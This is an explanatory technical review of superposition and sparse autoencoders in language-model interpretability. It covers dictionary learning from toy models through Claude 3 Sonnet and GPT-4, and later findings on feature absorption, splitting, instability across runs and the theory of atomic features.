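The toy results suggest a way to find a language model's features without knowing them in advance. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features, and only one is active at a time. The activation vectors lie on three rays from the origin, so plotting enough of them reveals the three directions. In a larger layer where two features can be active at once, the vectors lie on planes, and the features are the lines where many planes meet. The pattern becomes harder to see as more features are active together, but it remains as long as each vector combines only a few of them.

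Finding such directions is known as dictionary learning. Arora and colleagues had already used a version of it on word embeddings, and Elhage and colleagues suggested it in 2022 as one way to deal with superposition. Another was to train language models without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explained why Anthropic gave up on that approach. The company had trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

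Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition, because a neuron that responds to several features can give a lower loss than one that responds to a single feature. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off. Each input has exactly one of four equally common features, and each feature is followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only for the first feature, the network predicts the word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for the first two features, the network always guesses between two words, and its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

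### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer. Researchers record a language model's activations at one layer while it processes text, and train the autoencoder to rebuild them. For an activation vector x, it computes

f = ReLU(A(x − c) + b)

x̂ = c + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

The first step, the encoder, produces a long list f with one entry for each latent. The second, the decoder, adds up the latents' directions vᵢ, each multiplied by the latent's activity fᵢ. The list of directions is the dictionary. Training determines A, b, c and the directions. The autoencoder performs the toy network's two steps in the opposite order because it starts with the activations.

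Training minimizes the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the activities small and the directions long.

The penalty favors sparse solutions. Suppose the dictionary contains the "French" direction from the first example, (0.6, 0.8), and the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The activations for a French text of strength 1 are (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild them exactly with the French latent alone, for a penalty of λ, or with the two axes, for a penalty of 1.4λ. Training therefore favors the French latent.

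The penalty also makes every latent a little weaker than it should be. If a single latent with value f accounts for an activation of strength a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. Any feature with a strength below λ/2 disappears.

Researchers choose both λ and the number of latents. Raising λ makes fewer latents active at once but makes the reconstructions less accurate. A dictionary with more latents leaves out or merges fewer features, so it has room for rarer and more specific ones, but it takes more compute to train.

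Bricken and colleagues preferred autoencoders to more powerful dictionary learning algorithms for two reasons. Autoencoders can be trained on billions of examples, which is probably necessary to find rare features. A more powerful algorithm might also recover features that the language model itself cannot extract, whereas an autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer.

### A test with known features

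In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported a test of sparse autoencoders on artificial data. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions to serve as the true features, then generated about 15 million vectors, each a sum of roughly five features. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together or apart. Because they knew the true features, they could match each one to its most similar latent and average the cosine similarities. A score of 1 means that every true feature has a latent pointing in the same direction.

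The autoencoder recovered the features well for values of λ from about 0.03 to 0.3. The dictionary needed at least as many latents as there were features, but dictionaries up to eight times larger also worked. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the result with its own code.

Sharkey and his co-authors then tried a language model with 31 million parameters, where they could only look for indirect signs that the dictionary was the right size. One sign is the appearance of dead latents, because a dictionary with more latents than it needs can leave some that are never active. By this measure, a layer with 256 dimensions seemed to have about 100,000 features. A second method, comparing dictionaries of different sizes, was inconclusive. The results looked quite different from those on artificial data, perhaps because the autoencoders had not trained for long enough.

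The results from a tiny language model and from artificial data were more alike in a follow-up from early 2023, *Minor sparse coding update*, where the artificial data had eight times as many features as dimensions. The slides describe a random sample of 31 latents. Some had a clear meaning, such as the period after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". The researchers marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, and others were at least odd, such as one that responded to "parking" and "Im".

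The results on artificial data show that the method works when its assumptions are true, but the early results on language models were too mixed to show whether the assumptions hold for those models.

### Compound words and context neurons

Other researchers looked directly for superposition among a language model's neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a labeled property of the text from the activity of at most k neurons. The study covered more than 100 properties and seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

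One set of properties consisted of 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an early layer has to combine the two tokens. For each compound, the researchers found many neurons that distinguished it almost perfectly from pairs sharing only one of its words. But on a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One was active for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". On 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were for German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone looking only at its top examples would have missed nearly everything else it responded to.

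Three neurons each responded to "social security" and to many other things, but these other things mostly differed between neurons, so the sum of the three neurons' activities separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. The researchers believed this was the first example of superposition in the neurons of a real language model.

Compound words are well suited to superposition because there are many of them, each is rare, and only one can end at any given position in a text. The toy network packs features of this kind most tightly.

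The case is suggestive, but "social security" is a logical AND of two neighboring tokens, and one can read such ANDs even from a wide layer with random weights. A successful readout therefore doesn't establish that training arranged the neurons for this purpose. The researchers also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tended to have large input weights and negative biases, as they had predicted from toy constructions. This is weaker evidence of superposition than it looks, because a neuron that detects a single AND needs a negative bias even without superposition.

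Neurons in the middle layers often seemed to have one meaning. They responded to the context of a whole passage, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. One was active on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. Setting a French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, which has about 44 times as many neurons, the loss on French rose by only 0.2%.

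The researchers called these neurons seemingly monosemantic because ruling out every rare second meaning would require searching billions of tokens. They also warned against treating a property that needs several neurons as evidence of superposition. They found separate neurons for a person's gender, for whether the person is alive and for particular sports, so a probe for living female soccer players would need three neurons even if each had only one meaning.

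### Explaining every neuron in GPT-2

Probing finds only what researchers think to label. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the search for explanations, using one language model to explain the neurons of another:

1. They recorded how active each neuron in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL was on 60,000 short excerpts of text.
2. GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the strongest activations and wrote a short explanation of the neuron.
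3. GPT-4 then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other excerpts.
4. The explanation's score was based on the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

OpenAI reported in its summary of the work that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. GPT-4's explanations were somewhat worse than those written by people. Explanations of polysemantic neurons would be expected to score low because a short explanation can't cover several unrelated meanings, but a low score could also mean that GPT-4 missed a simple pattern. GPT-4 had particular trouble with neurons that depend on the previous or next token.

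A high score can also be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether the neurons responded to all and only the text their explanations described, and whether changing the neurons' activity affected the model as the explanations implied. Even the highest-scoring explanations had high error rates and little or no causal support.

Still, the procedure gave researchers a cheap way to compare neurons with autoencoder latents, and its cost soon fell. EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million latents in GPT-2 would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

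### Dictionaries for the residual stream

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made the first large comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of two Pythia models, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Each autoencoder took less than an hour to train on one GPU.

They scored 150 latents per layer with a version of the automated procedure and did the same for the stream's own axes, random directions, and the directions found by PCA and independent component analysis. The latents scored much higher in the early layers, but their advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one.

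The absolute scores were modest. The first five latents in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The highest-scoring one responded to the number 5 and, more weakly, to some names and nouns, so even a latent with a relatively high score could look somewhat polysemantic.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Cunningham and colleagues gave it sentences in which Alice hands something to Bob and had it predict the final name. They then replaced "Bob" with "Vanessa" and recorded the latents' activities. In the original sentences, they set selected latents to their values from the "Vanessa" versions, which should move the model's predictions toward "Vanessa". Changing a few latents moved the predictions further than changing the same number of PCA directions, with smaller changes to the activations. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so sparsity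 seems to matter.

Other interventions supported the interpretations of individual latents. One latent was active on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s". Two other latents covered apostrophes in contractions such as "we'll" and "don't".

The dictionaries were far from complete. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so the increase meant that the reconstruction had lost a lot of the information the model used for prediction.

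The method also worked less well on MLP layers, where the polysemantic neurons are. With twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the latents were active often enough to explain, which left fewer usable latents than neurons.

Two further results concern whether the latents are the model's true features. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the stream has dimensions were about as readable as larger ones, so readable latents alone are not evidence of superposition. Cunningham and colleagues also found that accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly as they varied λ, with no point beyond which additional latents hardly helped. They took this as some evidence against a single correct sparse decomposition of the activations, which might be expected to produce such a point.

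### Four thousand latents from 512 neurons

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied an MLP layer in a much simpler model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, and trained the autoencoders for longer. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. During training, they restarted dead latents using examples that the autoencoder rebuilt badly. Most of the analysis used a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 were still dead and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. That left 3,636, about seven for every neuron.

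One latent responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the tokens in the training text were in this script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. They made up 25% of the tokens on which it was most weakly active, so the latent also responded weakly to other text. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way. The neuron most correlated with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and at least 27 neurons had substantial weights in the latent's direction.

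Bricken and colleagues tested the latent's effects by changing its value. Setting it to zero on Arabic text made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, the model produced Arabic script instead. The autoencoder is trained only on the activations, not on their effects on the model's output, so these tests provide an independent check that the direction affects that output.

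They had chosen this latent because Arabic script is easy to identify. To find out whether latents in general were easier to interpret than neurons, one of the researchers rated a random sample of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Unlike the earlier ratings of SoLU neurons, these ratings covered weak as well as strong activations. They also took account of how each latent or neuron affected the model's predictions. The table also includes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude used an explanation to predict which tokens a latent or neuron makes more likely, and a comparison with a second transformer trained from different random starting weights.

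| Measure | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Median blind rating (maximum 14) | 0 | 12 |
| Claude's average accuracy on promoted tokens (chance is 50%) | 58% | 74% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in the second transformer | 0.46 | 0.72 |

A rating of 0 means that the researcher could not form a hypothesis. The only rater also worked on the project, but the gap is too large for a slight bias to explain. Similar latents appeared in a second transformer, which suggests that they are not accidents of one training run, though both transformers were trained on the same text.

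In a comment published with the paper, the researcher Neel Nanda reported replicating the main results on another one-layer model. He found that 92% of the latents had directions that ten or fewer neurons could not explain well, so for the most part the autoencoder was not simply picking out the clean neurons.

### A control with random weights

Readable latents could also come from the text itself. A text full of Arabic characters will produce activations that reflect those characters, even in a model that has learned nothing. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in the transformer and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations.

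In the automated test of activations, the shuffled model's latents had a higher median score than the trained model's. Many of the shuffled model's latents responded to a single token, which made them easy to explain. Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher. The human rater also preferred the trained model's latents overall. Claude's predictions about promoted tokens were no better than chance for the shuffled model, as expected with random output weights.

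*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found broadly similar quality scores for random and trained transformers across several sizes and layers. An automated score based on activations is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned. The interventions and the effects on output are better evidence.

Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the layer's contribution the dictionary captured. Replacing the neurons' activations with the reconstruction raised the loss 21% as much as removing the layer's output did, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the contribution. A dictionary with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. However, removing the layer is a very weak baseline. The researchers noted that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer could reach similarly high percentages.

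### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

A one-layer model can do very little, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with.

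The researchers had no direct measure of a dictionary's quality, so they used the training loss as a guide. The loss fell approximately as a power law as they used more computing power, and they used this pattern to decide how long to train the largest dictionary.

| Latents | Dead latents | Latents that remained active |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
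| 33.6 million | 65% | about 11.7 million |

A latent counted as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so some dead latents may respond to very rare features. Even so, a dictionary 32 times larger had only about 11 times as many latents that were not dead. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

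Many of the latents were much more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on activations from text. Others responded to flattery, deception or security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that a latent for deception doesn't show that the model deceives, because a model also needs to represent lies to read about them. Whether a concept had a latent depended on how often it occurred in text and on the size of the dictionary.

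The latents could also steer the model. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed activity, Claude described itself as the bridge. This is clear evidence that the direction affects behavior in a way that fits its label, but weaker evidence about the latent's normal role, since the latent never reaches such values in ordinary use.

In June 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream near the end of the model. For each token, they kept only the k most active latents and set the rest to zero, instead of penalizing activity. This let them choose the sparsity directly and avoided shrinking the latents that remained.

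They also used a more demanding measure of what the dictionary missed. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A small increase in loss can correspond to a large drop in ability, because lowering the loss of an already good model takes so much computing power. The dictionary may have captured most of what is easy to predict while missing much of what distinguishes GPT-4 from a weaker model.

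More computing power reduced the reconstruction error, but the researchers' fitted curve leveled off at about 9% of the variance rather than at zero. This could mean that part of the activations is not a sparse sum of directions, though extrapolating a fitted curve that far is risky.

### More latents than dimensions

These dictionaries contain many more directions than the layers have dimensions, but only a few directions are active at a time. Many of the directions are easy to interpret, and changing some of them affects the model in the expected way. This is what one would expect from superposition. Bricken and colleagues wrote that the results made them more confident in some version of the hypothesis.

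But the number of latents doesn't measure the number of features, because researchers set the dictionary size and the penalty makes the solution sparse. The colored shapes from Olah's essay show how this could mislead. Four colors and four shapes need only eight orthogonal directions, with no superposition. Suppose an autoencoder has sixteen latents. It can represent a red square with one latent for red and one for square, each with an activity of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. It can also use a single "red square" latent that points halfway between the two. Since the two directions are orthogonal, this latent needs an activity of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct the activations exactly, so training favors a latent for each of the sixteen combinations.

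The result would be sixteen readable, sparse latents in eight dimensions. Interventions would not reveal the mistake, because strengthening the "red square" latent strengthens both red and square.

Sparse autoencoders also merge separate features in practice. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes autoencoders that learned combinations of the true features, and mostly still did so when 75% of the examples contained a true feature on its own. In the one-layer transformer, one of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics or physics. The model might represent "the" and "physics" separately, and the sparsity penalty might have led the autoencoder to merge them.

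Bricken and colleagues thought at least some of these combinations were real features of the model. If "the" and "physics" each had their own direction, a one-layer model could only add their separate effects on the next word. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics would let the model predict words such as "Lagrangian" more sharply.

Sharkey and his co-authors did not have this problem in 2022 because their data was artificial, so they could compare every latent with a known feature. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) extends this kind of test to hundreds of thousands of artificial features, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies.

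## What the learned dictionaries missed or broke apart, 2024 to 2026

From 2024 onward, researchers found that learned dictionaries often don't behave as they should if a large model has a fixed list of features, like the one researchers wrote for the toy network. With such a list, sparse autoencoders should find roughly the same latents whatever the dictionary size and random starting weights, and each latent should be active whenever its feature is present.

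These failures don't necessarily count against superposition, because an autoencoder can fail even when a layer's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. If the same failure appears on artificial data with known features, finding it in a language model is weak evidence about whether the model has a list of features.

### Latents that split and combine

As dictionaries grow, several specific latents often replace a general one. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied. One latent responded to base64, a way of encoding data as text. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

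Splitting alone is compatible with the model having a fixed list of features. The list could include both general and specific features, and a small dictionary might only have room for the general ones. A large dictionary should then contain both kinds, but the general latent has often disappeared.

Leask and colleagues asked whether latents are canonical units, meaning that they form a unique and complete list and can't be broken into smaller parts. They compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2's residual stream, with 768 to 98,304 latents. To test completeness, they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. It usually did if the new latent had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent already there. The 1,536-latent dictionary had 657 such latents that the 768-latent one lacked, including one for "make sure". One would expect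 small dictionaries to leave some features out if the model has many.

Their other experiment is harder to reconcile with a fixed list of features. They trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary from a few shared pieces. It used about four pieces per direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the descriptions of a direction's pieces, it picked the right direction from five options 73% of the time.

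Leask and colleagues concluded that large dictionaries often combine simpler features because the sparsity penalty favors combining them, as with the colored shapes. But the pieces found by the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The model could also have a single feature for Einstein whose direction overlaps with those of related features. In Prieto and colleagues' toy network, trained on real word correlations, related words had overlapping directions although each word was a separate feature. The second autoencoder might have found shared pieces in those directions too.

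### A general latent that goes silent

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" in orthogonal directions, each with strength 1. The word "short" has both features. As with the red square, the sparsity penalty is lower if a single "short" latent points halfway between the two directions and covers both. The "starts with S" latent must then be inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would include that feature twice. It still activates on "sand" and "six", so a researcher looking at its examples would probably not notice that it misses "short".

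In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this case in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and named the problem absorption. One latent was active on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for spellings of "short" was active instead. The second latent's direction overlapped with "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the first's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount.

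Removing the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for S when it had to name the word's first letter. Chanin and colleagues then took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction and repeated the test. Removing the latent now had no significant effect, so that component had caused the earlier reduction.

Absorption differs from harmless splitting. In another Gemma dictionary, one latent responded to tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens beginning with a capital "L". A researcher who finds both can combine them to detect the letter. With absorption, the exceptions can be spread across many latents for individual words.

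Chanin and colleagues reproduced the problem with four known, mutually orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with another, its latent absorbed the more general feature. This example had no superposition, so the sparsity penalty caused the problem. In Gemma, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labeled activations) detected first letters better than the dictionaries' latents did, so the model has a usable direction for "starts with S" that the dictionaries describe badly.

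Sparse autoencoders can also miss most features when the features have no hierarchy. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated vectors from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, which OpenAI had used for GPT-4, recovered 43%. All four types found mainly the most common features.

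This is a severe test. The compressed sensing formula, k log(n/k), gives about 100 dimensions for these numbers, ignoring its unknown constant, so the features were near the limit of what can be recovered. But when all the features were equally common, the fourth type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none, so most of the autoencoders failed to extract information that was there.

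### What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary's errors can also contain information about what it is missing. In the first example, the text that is French with strength 2 and about dogs with strength 1 has the activations (2, 1). If the dictionary has only the "French" direction, (0.6, 0.8), its reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6) and its error is (0.8, −0.6), which is the missing "dogs" direction. The error is also a linear function of the activations, since the dot product of the activations with that direction gives the strength of "dogs".

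*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested how much of the error can be predicted from the model's activations, using published dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the activations explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. The size of the error was even more predictable, and larger dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

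The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, which fits the idea that larger dictionaries were gradually adding missing features. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as long as the number of active latents did. New autoencoders trained on the nonlinear error produced worse reconstructions and less interpretable latents than those trained on the predictable part. The language model still seemed to use the information in the nonlinear error, since leaving it out raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to the error's size.

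The autoencoder could also cause the nonlinear error, for example if its encoder assigns the wrong activities to the right directions. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for better activities, and the error fell only slightly. The error could also come from directions that absorption or splitting has distorted, and a better encoder would not fix those.

Alternatively, part of the activations may not be a sparse sum of directions. It might be dense or represent curved features. The leveling off in OpenAI's experiments with GPT-4 also suggested this. Of the problems with dictionaries, this is the strongest evidence against the view that *all* of a model's features are sparse directions, though it doesn't rule out superposition among the features that are.

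### Different random starting weights

If dictionaries recover a fixed list of features, retraining one from different random weights should give mostly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. Only 30% of latents were shared for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per dictionary, and 42% for a layer of the much smaller Pythia 160M, with 32,768.

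Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia layer, and about 35% of the latents appeared in only one. This is more than we would expect if each run were sampling from a longer list in the simplest way, by drawing its latents at random from the same list as every other run. A latent would then have a 58% chance of being absent from each of the other eight runs, so only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would appear in a single run.

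Most runs seem to find some of the same latents, but many other latents rarely appear in more than one run. Latents that appeared in every run tended to be active more often. Some of the less common latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The less common latents could be rare features from a very long list, or arbitrary ways of dividing up the activations. Larger dictionaries agreed less with each other, which is consistent with both explanations.

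A follow-up with many more runs supports a mixture of the two. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or nearly none. The unstable latents often responded to fragments of words, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions. Removing a quarter as many stable latents, which were active more often, harmed both much more.

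The unstable directions differed between runs but lay in much the same subspace. For example, if activations spread evenly over a plane, one run might cover it with three latents 120 degrees apart, and another with the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. Both sets can rebuild every vector in the plane, yet the closest latents from the two runs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5. In such a case the individual latents depend on the training run, even though the plane they span is a property of the model.

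The plane may still have true features. When Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial data with known features crowded into a small subspace, the autoencoders again recovered the subspace but not the features. An unstable latent is therefore poor evidence for or against a feature.

### Readable latents from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), the retitled version of the study of random transformers mentioned earlier, Heap, Lawson and colleagues also suggest why such networks have readable latents. Each word in a text is rare, and random layers may largely preserve this sparse structure. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, which destroys the structure, the explanations of the latents scored close to chance.

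They also found that latents in later layers of the trained model responded to a wider variety of tokens, while latents in the random versions responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The usual scores miss this difference. So an abstract latent from a late layer, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, is much better evidence of a learned feature than a latent for a single word.

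This weakens the argument that a model must have learned superposition if its dictionary has more readable latents than the model has dimensions. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens and usually only a few thousand dimensions, so even random token vectors must overlap, and the readable latents may just be a list of the vocabulary. That would still be superposition in a sense, but it would not show that training had packed learned features together.

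Korznikov and colleagues used a different control, in which they left the language model unchanged and restricted the autoencoder. They fixed either its directions or its encoder at random values, or let the directions move only slightly from a random start. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing specific facts, the restricted ones scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. So even success at changing a model's output is not strong evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions.

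The version with slightly movable directions still leaves plenty of room for learning, so the versions with completely fixed parts are cleaner controls. Each movable direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

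### What simple probes can do

If latents are the model's own features, they should help detect familiar properties of a text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods without autoencoders could match the apparent advantages of autoencoders. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that linear probes were better than autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training, and the team decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

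These results count against the learned dictionaries but not against the idea that features are directions. A linear probe is a direction, so its success suggests that the layer represents the property as one. Neither comparison tests superposition, because a probe can succeed whether or not the layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

### The case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) argues that a fixed list of features explains much of the dictionaries' inconsistency, although by late 2025 it was easy to conclude that large models have no such list or that autoencoders could not find it. The paper assumes that every activation vector is exactly a sparse sum of fixed directions, with at most K features active, and that the directions are not too redundant for the features to be recovered.

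If the inputs are varied enough, the list is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that describes all the activations exactly must use at least 2K latents for some inputs. Combining features into new units can shrink the dictionary, but it also makes some descriptions longer.

Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than the full list. For these, Peng and colleagues proved a "recovery principle", which says that a dictionary with m latents approximately recovers any feature that is common enough compared with all the features beyond the m most common put together. A growing dictionary should therefore add features from most to least common and keep those it already has. The proof assumes that the dictionary allows the right number of active latents and that no two features always occur together. A second version allows for general features that are active whenever a specific one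 is.

The guarantee is fairly weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², a dictionary of 10,000 latents is certain to recover only on the order of 100 features. Autoencoders recovered far more in simulations. What makes the theory useful is that it leads to three predictions:

- Many latents in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different text should share the features that are common in both.
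- A sufficiently large dictionary should contain both general features and their more specific versions.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using about 90 million texts. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in all five larger sizes. For the 32,768-latent dictionaries, the figure was 49% for the Google model and 39% for the Nemotron model. More common latents were more likely to have matches, as the theory predicts.

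Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. PCA directions overlapped by at most 15%, and usually by close to zero. This supports the prediction about different data, although PCA is a weak baseline because it forces its directions to be orthogonal and fits them to each collection's variance.

The prediction about general and specific features is directly relevant to absorption. In the Google model, one latent detected words beginning with "a" better than any other. The table shows the percentage of words with each two-letter beginning that activated it.

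| Latents in dictionary | Active per text | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general "a" latent on most of those words, and each also contained part of the general "a" direction. In the largest dictionary, the general latent was again active on nearly all the words, alongside the specific ones.

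But the largest dictionary also allowed four times as many active latents. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every size, the dip disappeared. The return of the general latent is therefore better evidence about sparsity than about size. This fits Chanin and colleagues' explanation of absorption, although they had concluded that adjusting size and sparsity would not be enough to eliminate it. Sparsity may also explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, who used the same sparsity penalty for GPT-2 dictionaries of every size. A penalty that suits a small dictionary may cause a larger one to combine features.

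### Do embedding models settle the matter?

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which other software compares with the vectors of other texts. A language model's residual stream has a vector for every token, and later layers compute with these vectors. The vectors may contain partial results and next-word predictions that an embedding doesn't need. The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found also casts doubt on the assumption that a language model's activations are exactly sparse sums.

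Matching dictionaries don't establish that a model uses the features either. Two dictionaries might match because of common topics and words in the texts, which even a random network could preserve. Peng and colleagues matched latents across the two embedding models by their activity and found about 11,000 pairs among the 131,072 latents in each. These pairs could reflect features that both models learned or structure already in the text. A randomly initialized model would be a better control than PCA for telling the two explanations apart.

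The figures are similar to those for language models. When Peng and colleagues retrained a dictionary of 32,768 latents for the Google model from new random weights, 54.5% of the latents had a match. Paulo and Belrose found 42% for a dictionary of the same size, using a stricter definition of a match. The threshold of 0.7 in both cases allows directions to be about 45 degrees apart, so matched latents may not represent exactly the same thing.

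The two teams disagree mainly about the unmatched latents. Paulo and Belrose take them as a sign that dictionaries are useful ways of dividing up the activations, not lists of what the model uses. If the atomic theory is right, many of these latents should be rare features that a larger dictionary would recover reliably. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on residual streams next. One could take latents that appear in only one of several small dictionaries and check whether they appear in every run of a much larger one that allows enough active latents. True features should, while arbitrary divisions of a shared subspace should keep changing between runs.

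## Feature geometry measured in large models, 2024 to 2026

Even an imperfect dictionary gives researchers thousands of directions from a large model. They can use these to test predictions from the toy network about regular shapes and correlated features, as well as the network's built-in assumption that each feature is a single direction.

### Looking for polytopes

The most distinctive prediction is that dimensionalities cluster at fractions such as 1/2 and 2/3. Nobody seems to have reported such clusters in a trained language model. Prieto and colleagues write that researchers have found circles and groups of related features instead of regular polytopes. But the best-known studies of feature geometry don't calculate dimensionalities, so this prediction is untested.

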